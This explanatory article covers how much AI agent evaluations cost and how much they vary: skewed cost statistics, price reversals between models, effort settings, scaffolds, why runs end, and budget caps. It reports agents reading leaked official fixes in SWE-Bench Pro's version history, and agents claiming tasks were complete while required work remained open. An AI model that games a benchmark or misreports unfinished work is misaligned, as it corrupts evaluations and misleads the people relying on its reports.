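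Ouyang and colleagues used repeated runs of the same tasks to test predicted ranges as well as single guesses. Each range was meant to have a 90% chance of containing the actual total. The ranges the agent supplied before starting contained it only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast, which learns from the logs of earlier runs, reached 82.0%, but its ranges were more than twice as wide.

Before a run started, TokenCast's single-number forecasts had an error 2.2% larger than the strongest competing method's, averaged over four benchmarks and six models. When TokenCast could update its forecast after each call, its error was 27.8% smaller, and its ranges contained the actual total 91.2% of the time. Much of what determines the cost seems to become visible only as the agent works. Someone planning an evaluation will probably learn more from a few dozen trial runs than from asking the model.

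### Averages when a few runs cost far more

Trial runs raise the problem of how to summarize them. Say that 95 of 100 runs cost $1 each and the other five cost $40 each. The median, the middle value when you sort the runs by cost, is $1. The mean is

(95 × $1 + 5 × $40) / 100 = $2.95

No run cost anything near $2.95, and the five expensive runs account for $200 of the $295 total.

You need the mean for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total. Someone who used the median to budget for another 100 runs would set aside $100 but should expect to spend $295. The median is more useful for describing a typical run, such as when a developer wants to know what the next bug fix is likely to cost.

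Health economists have the same problem, since a few very sick patients can account for much of a hospital's spending. Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010), in *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, describe wide agreement in their field that policy makers need the mean, even though statisticians often prefer other measures for skewed data. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a literature review, recommends reporting the mean for budgeting and the median to show what to expect in an individual case.

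Pan and colleagues chose medians for time, tokens and tool calls in BIABench because runs that reached the time limit created a long tail. If fewer than half of the runs hit the limit, the median is the same whether the stopped runs would have needed another five minutes or another five hours. But they report dollars as a mean, so dividing an agent's mean cost by its median tokens doesn't give its average price per token.

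The mean is harder to estimate. The usual rough 95% interval is

mean ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the costs and *n* is the number of runs. In the example, *s* is $8.54 and *n* is 100, so the interval runs from $1.28 to $4.62. After 100 runs, the evaluator still can't say whether the average cost is closer to $1.50 or $4.50.

The upper end of even this interval is too low, because the interval is symmetric and the costs are skewed. If every run costs either $1 or $40, the only unknown is the share of expensive runs. When 5 out of 100 runs are expensive, a standard exact interval for that share is 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to a mean cost between $1.64 and $5.40. Mihaylova and colleagues recommend simple methods for large samples, where the sample mean is close to normally distributed, and checking the assumptions for smaller ones.

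With very few runs, the interval can be useless. An evaluator who makes only 20 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no expensive run, and would then report a mean of $1 with no uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't help, because resampling twenty $1 runs produces only more $1 runs. To estimate the mean to within 10%, the evaluator would need about 3,200 runs.

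### Repeats are no substitute for tasks

The formula above treats all runs as independent, but four runs at one task have that task in common. If an evaluator draws *T* tasks from a wider population and runs each one *R* times, the variance of the average cost is

σ²(task) / *T* + σ²(run) / (*T* × *R*)

The first σ² is the variance between the tasks' true average costs, and the second is the variance in cost between repeats of the same task. Repeating each task more times shrinks only the second term.

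If the standard deviation of cost is $3 between tasks and $1 between repeats of the same task, running 50 tasks once each gives an average cost with a standard error of 45 cents. Running each task four times quadruples the price but lowers the standard error only to 43 cents. Running 200 different tasks once each would cost about the same as those repeats and lower it to 22 cents. An evaluator who ran each of 50 tasks four times but analyzed the results as 200 independent runs would also report about 22 cents, about half the correct figure of 43 cents.

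Repeats help more if the question is only what the agent costs on these particular 50 tasks. The variation between tasks then no longer adds to the standard error, and running each task four times instead of once halves it from 14 cents to 7. Readers can't answer both questions from a single figure for variation in cost, so evaluators need to report the variation between tasks and between repeats separately. Pan and colleagues did this for BIABench's scores, where repeats accounted for six times as much variance as the choice of agent, but not for costs.

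Run-to-run variation also makes comparisons less certain. In the study of code cleanliness, the difference in input tokens between the two versions of the code ranged from −47% to +44% depending on the task, with a median of −4.5%. According to the paper, a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise. That seems right, because if the highest of ten runs is typically 2.5 times the lowest, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is about 13%.

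Evaluators can remove much of the variation between tasks by comparing agents on the same tasks. *FlowPlan* (2026), which evaluates a method for making coding agents cheaper, reports both the mean and median tokens per task and tests differences in the mean with a paired permutation test. This test takes the difference between two methods on each task, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. With 40 such comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the study uses a stricter threshold.

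## Why can a model with cheaper tokens cost more per task?

A model with a low price per token costs more per task if it uses enough extra tokens to outweigh the discount. Counting only output, the costs of two models A and B compare as follows:

cost of A / cost of B = (price of A / price of B) × (tokens of A / tokens of B)

In February 2026, Google charged $3 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI charged $14 for GPT-5.2, 4.7 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash therefore cost less on a task only if it wrote less than 4.7 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

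*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model with cheaper tokens wrote 12 times as many tokens as the other model. Both models correctly answered a lottery question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a similar method. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the token counts and the prices above.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
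|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of all output | 1.43 cents | 3.70 cents |
| Cost of the visible answer alone | 0.79 cents | 0.18 cents |

The visible answers were almost the same length, so on those alone Gemini 3 Flash would have been far cheaper. With reasoning included, it cost about 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.2. (The paper's caption says that GPT-5.2 used 562 reasoning tokens, but the figure shows that 562 is the length of its answer. The gap in reasoning is therefore 25-fold, not the 20-fold that the text gives.)

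One pair of replies could be a fluke, since the same model can reason for longer or shorter on the same question. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each AIME question five more times. The longest of the six replies used at most 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest for GPT-5.2, and at most twice as many for Gemini 3 Flash, differences too small to explain a 25-fold gap.

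### How often list prices mislead

To find out how common such reversals are, Chen and colleagues ran eight models on 11,872 questions in nine sets, covering mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and open-ended chat. None of the tasks involved an agent; each model got one prompt and gave one reply. The researchers ranked the models by list price, defined as the input price plus the output price, and again by what each set of questions actually cost.

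Eight models form 28 pairs, which makes 252 comparisons across nine tasks. In 55 of these comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run.

The paper's cost table shows which models account for the 55 reversals, and many are less surprising than the total suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 is involved in 25 of them. It was cheap because it was the only model the researchers ran without extended reasoning. Another 16 come from two pairs of models with nearly equal list prices: Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50) against Kimi K2.5 ($3.60), and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00) against GPT-5.2 ($15.75). Few buyers would expect a 3% or 12% difference in list price to determine which model is cheaper to run.

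That leaves 14 reversals in 171 comparisons, about 8%, between reasoning models whose list prices differ by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is a starting estimate of how often a reasoning model with clearly lower token prices costs more to run, at least for single questions.

Haiku also accounts for the largest reversal, a factor of 28. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.47 and Haiku cost $7.84, although Haiku's list price was 1.7 times as high. Gemini 3 Flash generated 71 million reasoning tokens on the 3,000 questions, and Haiku generated about 6,000. The largest reversal in the table between two models that both reasoned was 8.9-fold, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $366.68 on that test, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.23, although its list price was about twice as high. The study didn't compare accuracy, so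 some of the cheaper answers may have been worse.

Totals across several benchmarks also depend on how many questions come from each one. Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than GPT-5.2 over all nine tasks, but it was cheaper on five of them. MMLU-Pro and a programming benchmark made up 59% of Gemini's total bill, so with fewer questions from those two, Gemini could have been cheaper overall.

### Taking reasoning off the bill

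To test whether reasoning tokens cause the reversals, Chen and colleagues set the cost of those tokens to zero and recalculated every bill. The average number of reversals per task fell by 70%, from 6.1 to 1.8. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between the two rankings, rose from 0.563 to 0.873.

The two results are really one. With 28 pairs and no ties, tau is

τ = 1 − 2 × (number of reversals) / 28

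so tau has to rise when the reversals fall.

The test subtracts the cost of reasoning from runs in which the models still reasoned. This shows how much reasoning contributed to the cost, but it can't predict what the models would cost with reasoning switched off, because they would then write different answers. An agent would also take different steps, which can raise the total cost.

### From single answers to agents

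In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published a second version of the study with 12 tasks, including some for agents. The share of reversals rose to 32%. The agent tasks probably account for some of the increase, but the researchers also changed the set of models (the new version includes GPT-5.4, for example), so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher.

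The second version also divides each cost gap among its causes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Some such method is necessary because the effect of changing one factor depends on which others have already changed. Take the lottery question, with price and token count as the only two factors. To get from GPT-5.2's 1.43 cents to Gemini 3 Flash's 3.70 cents, we can change the factors in either order:

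- Price first: the lower price saves 1.13 cents on GPT-5.2's few tokens, and the extra tokens then add 3.39 cents at the lower price.
- Tokens first: the extra tokens add 15.84 cents at GPT-5.2's price, and the lower price then saves 13.57 cents.

The Shapley value of a factor is its average effect over all the orders in which the factors can be changed. Here the lower price lowers the cost by 7.35 cents and the extra tokens raise it by 9.62 cents, leaving the gap of 2.27 cents. The same method works with more factors, but there are more orders to average over.

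The cost of an agent task depends heavily on the number of turns as well as on reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. According to Moon's summary of their findings in *The Price of Thinking* (2026), reasoning tokens drive the cost reversals on single questions, while extra turns and longer context matter in agent tasks.

An agent normally re-sends its history at each step, so without caching, its input cost grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model whose tokens are a fifth of the price therefore loses its cost advantage once it takes about √5, or 2.2, times as many steps. Suppose two agents each add 2,000 tokens to the history per step. One uses a model priced at $1 per million input tokens and takes 60 steps, while the other uses a model priced at $5 and takes 25. Input costs $3.66 for the agent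 with the cheaper tokens and $3.25 for the other.

If both providers bill cached input at a tenth of the normal rate, and we ignore the charge for cache writes, the cost falls to $0.47 for the agent with the cheaper tokens and $0.55 for the other, so the ranking reverses.

### Models that use more tokens on every kind of task

A model may use many tokens because it attempts harder problems or because it works inefficiently on all of them. Bai and colleagues collected 16,000 coding runs in which all eight models attempted the same tasks in the same scaffold, which helps distinguish these explanations. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

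The researchers then looked separately at the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that every model failed. The models ranked in nearly the same order by token use on both sets. The differences remained even on the tasks that every model solved, which suggests that they don't arise only because some models keep working on hard problems that others abandon.

On the solved tasks, the models that used more tokens opened and edited more files, and for several of them, about half of these actions repeated an earlier one on the same file. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 opened and edited fewer files and repeated fewer actions.

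Most of the eight models used more tokens on the tasks that all eight failed. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi-K2, which had the lowest accuracy and the highest token use. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents keep searching, retrying and rereading because they can't reliably recognize a hopeless task.

That is plausible, but persistence isn't the only thing that affects the size of the gap. The failed tasks were presumably harder, and might have taken longer even for an agent that stopped sensibly. A model that uses more tokens on everything will also tend to show a larger absolute increase. If one model goes from 1 million to 1.5 million tokens and another from 4 million to 6 million, both have increased by half.

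The comparison counts tokens, so price differences can't explain the result. Every model used the same scaffold, but Kimi-K2 might use fewer tokens in one that suited it better. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a model's behavior from that of its tokenizer.

### The cheapest model changes with the benchmark

The order of the models is fairly stable within SWE-bench Verified, but not across benchmarks. The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, records what models cost when they run in the OpenHands scaffold. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the index's figures for three models as of June 2026. One is labeled only "Claude 5", which doesn't specify the model within that generation.

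| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro, per pass | GPT-5.5, per pass | Claude 5, per pass | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified, where it costs 23% more than GPT-5.5. It is the cheapest on Commit0, a benchmark where agents write software libraries, and costs 79% less than GPT-5.5 there. Claude 5 is the cheapest on SWE-bench Verified and the most expensive on three of the other four benchmarks.

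Unless a provider changed its prices between passes, each model had the same price list on every row, so the changes in order must come from how many tokens each model used and how many of them were cached. No single price per token for each model could predict the order on all five rows.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the cheapest model for one pass through all five benchmarks, at $2,747, compared with $3,095 for GPT-5.5 and $5,699 for Claude 5, although it is the expensive option on SWE-bench Verified alone. These figures don't account for scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $64 on Commit0, about $1.19 per task, could mean that it worked efficiently or that it gave up early.

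### One model, several effort settings

Many reasoning models let the user set how much they reason before they answer or act. This setting doesn't change the price per token, but it can change the total cost as much as switching models does.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of effort by changing only the effort setting for each of eight models and keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. It compared costs on the tasks that each model solved at every setting, where extra effort produced no additional solutions.

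On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, raising the effort setting from "low" to "xhigh" (extra high) multiplied the average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, the same change multiplied the cost by 4.5 for Sol and 5.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all the models and benchmarks, the largest difference between the lowest and highest settings was 42-fold. The "max" setting was too expensive to test on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

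These differences can make a model with cheaper tokens cost more per task. GPT-5.6 Terra's tokens cost roughly half as much as Sol's. If the two models used the same number of tokens at "low", and Terra's cost rose with effort as Sol's did on SWE-Bench Pro, then Terra at "xhigh" would cost more than twice as much as Sol at "low".

Higher effort raised Sol's average cost on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks from $0.27 to $1.24. Input accounted for 43 cents of the increase, because the agent made 28.4 model calls per task instead of 14.7 and each call re-sent the growing history. The rest was for output, including reasoning.

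Some of the extra work on SWE-Bench Pro may have been searching for leaked answers. The cost figures come from the benchmark's original environment, where the code's version history could contain the official fix. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at "low" and 75% at "xhigh". The multipliers for SWE-Bench Pro may not apply to a benchmark without this flaw. The study also ran each agent task only once per setting, so individual multipliers are noisy, though the increase appears across models.

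### Why no reasoning can cost more than a little

Switching reasoning off sometimes makes an agent more expensive to run. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 5.4 model calls at "low" and 21.5 at "none", and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

The reason is again the history. Luna made four times as many calls, and its input cost rose 12-fold, from 0.21 cents to 2.58 cents. If each call adds the same amount of text, four times as many calls mean up to 16 times as much input, so a 12-fold increase is about what we would expect. The savings on Luna's reasoning were small by comparison.

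Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest only after a failure. On a version of SWE-Bench Pro without the leaked fixes, this cost a median of 15.5% less across the eight models than always using the highest setting, counting both attempts. The policy is reasonable for a company that can check the work automatically. On a leaderboard it would be unfair to the other agents, because the benchmark's own grader would tell the agent when to try again.

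### "High" is not a unit

Running every model at "high" doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the setting names don't refer to a common amount of reasoning and models don't all offer the same settings. According to Sun and colleagues, "high" is the lowest setting at which GLM-5.2 reasons at all, while GPT-5.6 Sol has "low" and "medium" below it. Kimi K3 offers only "low", "high" and "max", with no way to turn reasoning off.

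Developers also create effort settings in different ways. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Qwen3's thinking is cut off when it reaches a set budget. These methods don't ensure that "high" on one model matches "high" on another.

Default effort settings also differ between models, so leaving the setting out doesn't solve the problem. Moon examined the defaults in July 2026 by reading the documentation and sending test requests. The default was "medium" on the three GPT-5.6 models and "high" on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. According to the documentation, Opus 4.8 also has reasoning switched off by default, so even Claude models with the same default effort can behave differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort setting.

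In Moon's tests on 30 AIME questions, all run with the default setting, GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.3 cents per question, Sonnet 5 cost 7.0 cents and Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents. These figures are useful to someone using the defaults, but they reflect differences in both model and setting, since Terra ran at "medium" and the others at "high". In a separate test on just five questions, GPT-5.4 mini cost four times as much at "high" as at "low", while Sonnet 5 cost about three times as much as Terra in the main test.

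Moon's main experiment compared Sonnet 5 with itself. Half of the 300 requests explicitly asked for high effort, and the other half omitted the setting, which is equivalent according to Anthropic's documentation. The explicit requests still cost 15% more, averaging 8.0 cents against 7.0. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.2 to 2.0 cents.

This is weak evidence that the documentation is wrong. The median costs were almost identical, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so a few expensive replies produced most of the difference. One 39-cent reply accounts for about a quarter of it. The explicit request also always came first in the queue, and Moon notes that the design can't separate the request's wording from its position. The experiment is more useful as a warning about small comparisons, because two settings that should be the same differed by 15% with 150 replies on each side.

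### The scaffold's share

Evaluators often publish a result under the model's name alone, although the scaffold also affects the cost. For example, one web agent's scaffold might add 8,000 tokens of page text to the history at each step, while another adds a 1,500-token screenshot. Over 20 steps, the first sends 1.68 million input tokens and the second 315,000. With the same model and no caching, the first scaffold's input costs 5.3 times as much. The second would still be cheaper if the agent needed up to 46 steps to make up for information missing from the screenshots.

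HAL tested two scaffolds of roughly these kinds on Online Mind2Web. Browser-Use controls the browser through automation software, and SeeAct works from screenshots. One agent's pass on that benchmark cost $1,577 and another's cost $171. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold gap combines differences in token prices, model behavior and scaffolds. The two totals alone aren't enough to determine how large each difference is.

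Such mixed comparisons are common because cleaner ones have been scarce. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier evaluations of the models they tested, and found only two of their nine benchmarks on which anyone had run at least four of those models in the same scaffold. Their own study has usable results from two scaffolds on only three benchmarks.

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change one part of the scaffold give more reliable evidence about how scaffolds affect cost. In the examples from earlier sections, trimming the history halved token use on one task, but trimming tool output raised the cost. An evaluator therefore can't assume that giving the model less to read will save money.

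To separate the effects of model and scaffold, an evaluator has to run each model in each scaffold. Suppose that the four passes cost these amounts:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $100 | $300 |
| Model B | $200 | $250 |

Switching from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 triples the cost of model A but raises the cost of model B by only a quarter. Model A is cheaper than B in scaffold 1 and more expensive in scaffold 2. An evaluator who ran only A in scaffold 1 and B in scaffold 2 would report that B costs 2.5 times as much as A, and could not tell that which model is cheaper depends on the scaffold.

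## What ends a run, and how do spending limits change the score?

Some runs end because the agent submits an answer, and others end because the evaluator's budget runs out. A bigger budget can change the result only in the second case, so an evaluator has to record why each run stopped to know whether a low score reflects the agent or the budget. Runs stop for six main reasons.

| Ending | What happens | Could a higher cap change the result? |
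|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | It hands in an answer, right or wrong | No |
| The agent gives up | It reports that it can't finish, or hands in nothing | No |
| The run reaches a cap | Dollars, tokens, steps or time run out during the work | Yes |
| The context fills | The history outgrows what the model can read at once | Only if the scaffold can shorten the history |
| An error or refusal intervenes | Software fails, or the provider declines to continue | No, though a rerun might |
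| The evaluator halts the run | A person or an automatic rule stops a run with budget left | No, unless the rule changes too |

The first two are hard to tell apart, because an agent often calls the same tool when it finishes, mistakenly concludes that it has finished, or gives up. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent called the finish tool while required work was still open. In all but 3% of these 744 runs, the agent had started the work.

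*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found a similar pattern on AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks. Agents ended 65.6% of the runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget, and in 86.7% of those runs they finished by claiming the work was complete. The last submission beat the agent's earlier ones only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Agents seem to stop because they have just submitted something, whether or not it was an improvement.

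Agents are also slow to recognize a hopeless task. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether they could still succeed within the budget. In failed runs of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. They predicted success much less often only in the last fifth of the run.

### Which endings are common?

How runs end depends heavily on the benchmark. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each command-line task. Of its 660 unresolved runs, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working, 19% ended because the agent stopped on its own, and 3% ended because the evaluation software failed. In BABA-Bench, the cap of 150 actions ended only 219 of the 1,053 incomplete runs (21%). Raising these limits could therefore turn at most 79% of the failures into successes on the first benchmark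 and at most 21% on the second.

The effect of raising the limit also depends on the model. In BABA-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 steps, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Another model, Inkling, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Doubling the limit probably wouldn't change Gemini's score, but it might raise Inkling's.

Errors and refusals are rarer, but evaluators handle them differently. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, counted two runs of Gemini 4 Argon as failures because the provider refused to continue them. Other evaluators rerun such tasks, which removes the failure from the score but adds to the bill. Counting refusals as failures makes more sense for measuring what a customer would get from the model than for measuring what the model is able to do.

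### When the context fills

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. When a run's history outgrows the window, the scaffold can end the run, drop the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model replace them with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* compares truncation and compaction on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. With compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher and used fewer output tokens. According to OpenAI, truncation discards the model's earlier observations and keeps the context window nearly full for much of the task, which can slightly impair performance.

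A later result suggests that context management can greatly affect scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in the benchmark's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. In a scaffold with OpenAI's own context management, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". That scaffold both compacts the history and preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so the higher score can't be attributed to compaction alone.

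### Decisions about a whole pass

Evaluators also limit spending on whole passes, which affects a leaderboard differently from limits on single runs. For example, Kapoor and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web instead of Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected Opus 4.1 to cost $20,000. That is more than 12 times the cost of the most expensive pass on that benchmark's leaderboard, though the estimate may cover several passes. Readers can't infer from the missing result how well Opus 4.1 would have done, and because of the gap, HAL's counts for that model are out of eight benchmarks instead of nine.

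As of November 2026, the general policy of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, caps an evaluation at $10,000 per "run", meaning a pass. ARC Prize makes one pass and calculates the cost from retail prices. It may leave out some reasoning levels, usually high ones, if the provider's service keeps timing out, and it promises to explain any omission.

According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and marks tasks as incorrect if a model didn't get to them. The second rule lowers the score of a system that stops early. For example, a system that solves 60 of the first 80 tasks and never reaches the other 20 would score 60%, although it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted.

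ARC Prize doesn't seem to apply its $10,000 limit strictly. The policy allows no exceptions, but ARC Prize published two GPT-6 Astra results that exceeded the limit. The model's 62.7% score cost $26,098, according to The Next Web, and its best score, 99.9% in the other scaffold, cost $18,817. ARC Prize's leaderboard page still listed the limit in September 2026, after those results came out.

### A cap on actions

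ARC-AGI-3 also limits each run. Its games consist of levels, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each completed level as

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

where the ratio can't exceed 1.15. An evaluation of the strongest models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the evaluators stop an agent once it has taken five times the median number of human actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow would earn at most (1/5)², or 4%, for the level.

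That argument leaves out the levels that come afterwards. An agent has to complete the levels in order, so one that can't get past level 2 presumably scores nothing on levels 3 to 5, which count for more. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on every level except level 2, where it needs six times as many actions. The five levels have weights of 1 to 5, so without the cap it would score

(1 + 2/36 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 87%

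With the cap, it would get only the 1/15 for level 1, or 6.7%. Such an agent may be rare. The best model at the benchmark's release scored 0.5%, so it probably had few points to lose on later levels. But the cap could lower the score more for a strong agent that does badly on one level.

A cap on actions doesn't limit the cost either, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, and a model can reason at any length between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in the configuration that cost $26,098, needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution.

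### How large are the caps?

Many software engineering benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, even for work that would take a person weeks. The limit used is often hard to find. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) collected 61 papers, leaderboards and company announcements that report results on seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 93% gave no dollar limit. Some may have had no limit to report, but readers can't tell which.

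The table lists some caps that evaluators have disclosed.

| Evaluation | Cap on one run |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, original paper | 50 turns and $2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's leaderboard | 50 to 250 turns |
| BABA-Bench | 150 actions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes |
| FrontierSWE | 20 hours |
| FrontierMath, as run by Epoch AI | 1 million tokens |
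| MirrorCode, leaderboard version | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |

Each unit favors different agents. A time limit helps models that respond quickly, a dollar limit helps models with low prices, and a limit on turns helps models that do a lot in each turn. Converting between units requires data from actual runs. McFadyen and colleagues estimate from their own logs that SWE-Bench Pro's 50 turns correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns therefore allow 34 times as many tokens. Most of that increase is expected if an agent re-sends its history at each step, which alone would multiply the tokens by about 25.

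MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has by far the largest budget in the table. Agents must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. They can run the visible tests as often as they like without ending the run, which should reduce premature submissions. But on average 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can pass every visible test, submit and still fail.

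One run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. It presumably comes from the original study, which set no time limit. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have ended the run little more than a third of the way through, at a cost of roughly $960 if spending was steady. Epoch AI warns that scores from the original study and the leaderboard aren't directly comparable.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model fully solved any of the large tasks, so the $2,600 probably didn't buy a complete solution. Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, which it rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. The best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI treats this as solved in its discussion, although the benchmark's formal standard requires passing every test.

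The token limit is so high that it hardly limits spending. The full 10 billion tokens would cost $5,000 if they were all cached input at $0.50 per million, or $50,000 if they were all uncached input at $5 per million. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard covers 30 tasks with three attempts at each. Even if every attempt cost only as much as the gotree run, the 90 attempts would cost about $22,600.

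### What does a larger budget buy?

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most thorough test of this question. Their main experiment used six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. The caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens, and the scaffold compacted the history when it grew too long.

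Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the scaffold showed the agent whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other half, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. To avoid endless loops, a second model stopped a run once at least three submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer.

The researchers didn't have to repeat the experiment for every budget. For each run they noted the best score *s* and the number of tokens κ the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

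*S*(*t*) = *s* if κ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

Averaging *S*(*t*) over all the runs gives a curve of score against budget. The table compares the score at each benchmark's typical published budget with the score at the full cap. Where typical budgets cover a range, the table uses the top of the range. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
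|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, as they note. The experiment raised Terminal-Bench's budget by only 37%, and the gain per doubling was higher than on Humanity's Last Exam.

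The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is imprecise. The researchers used only 12 of its problems, so the gain equals less than a problem and a half. It also varied a lot between models.

The researchers also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a company network, three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have leveled off because it could get no further, and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

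Newer models usually gained more from a large budget, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early, while those of later models generally kept rising.

### How many runs needed the money?

In the runs with feedback, an agent stopped as soon as it succeeded, so every run that used up its budget was a failure. Those runs made up 13.2% of the total on Terminal-Bench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. An unlimited budget could have raised each benchmark's score by at most that many percentage points.

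Most other failed runs ended when the agent kept submitting the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, this happened in 31% of the runs with feedback. Those agents had tokens left, so raising the cap wouldn't have helped, though a different scaffold or a less strict stopping rule might have.

Part of the gain also comes from extra guesses. Each run keeps its best score, so the curve can't fall even if the agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The main results therefore show the best an agent can achieve with a larger budget, and a user who doesn't know which submission is correct may get a worse result.

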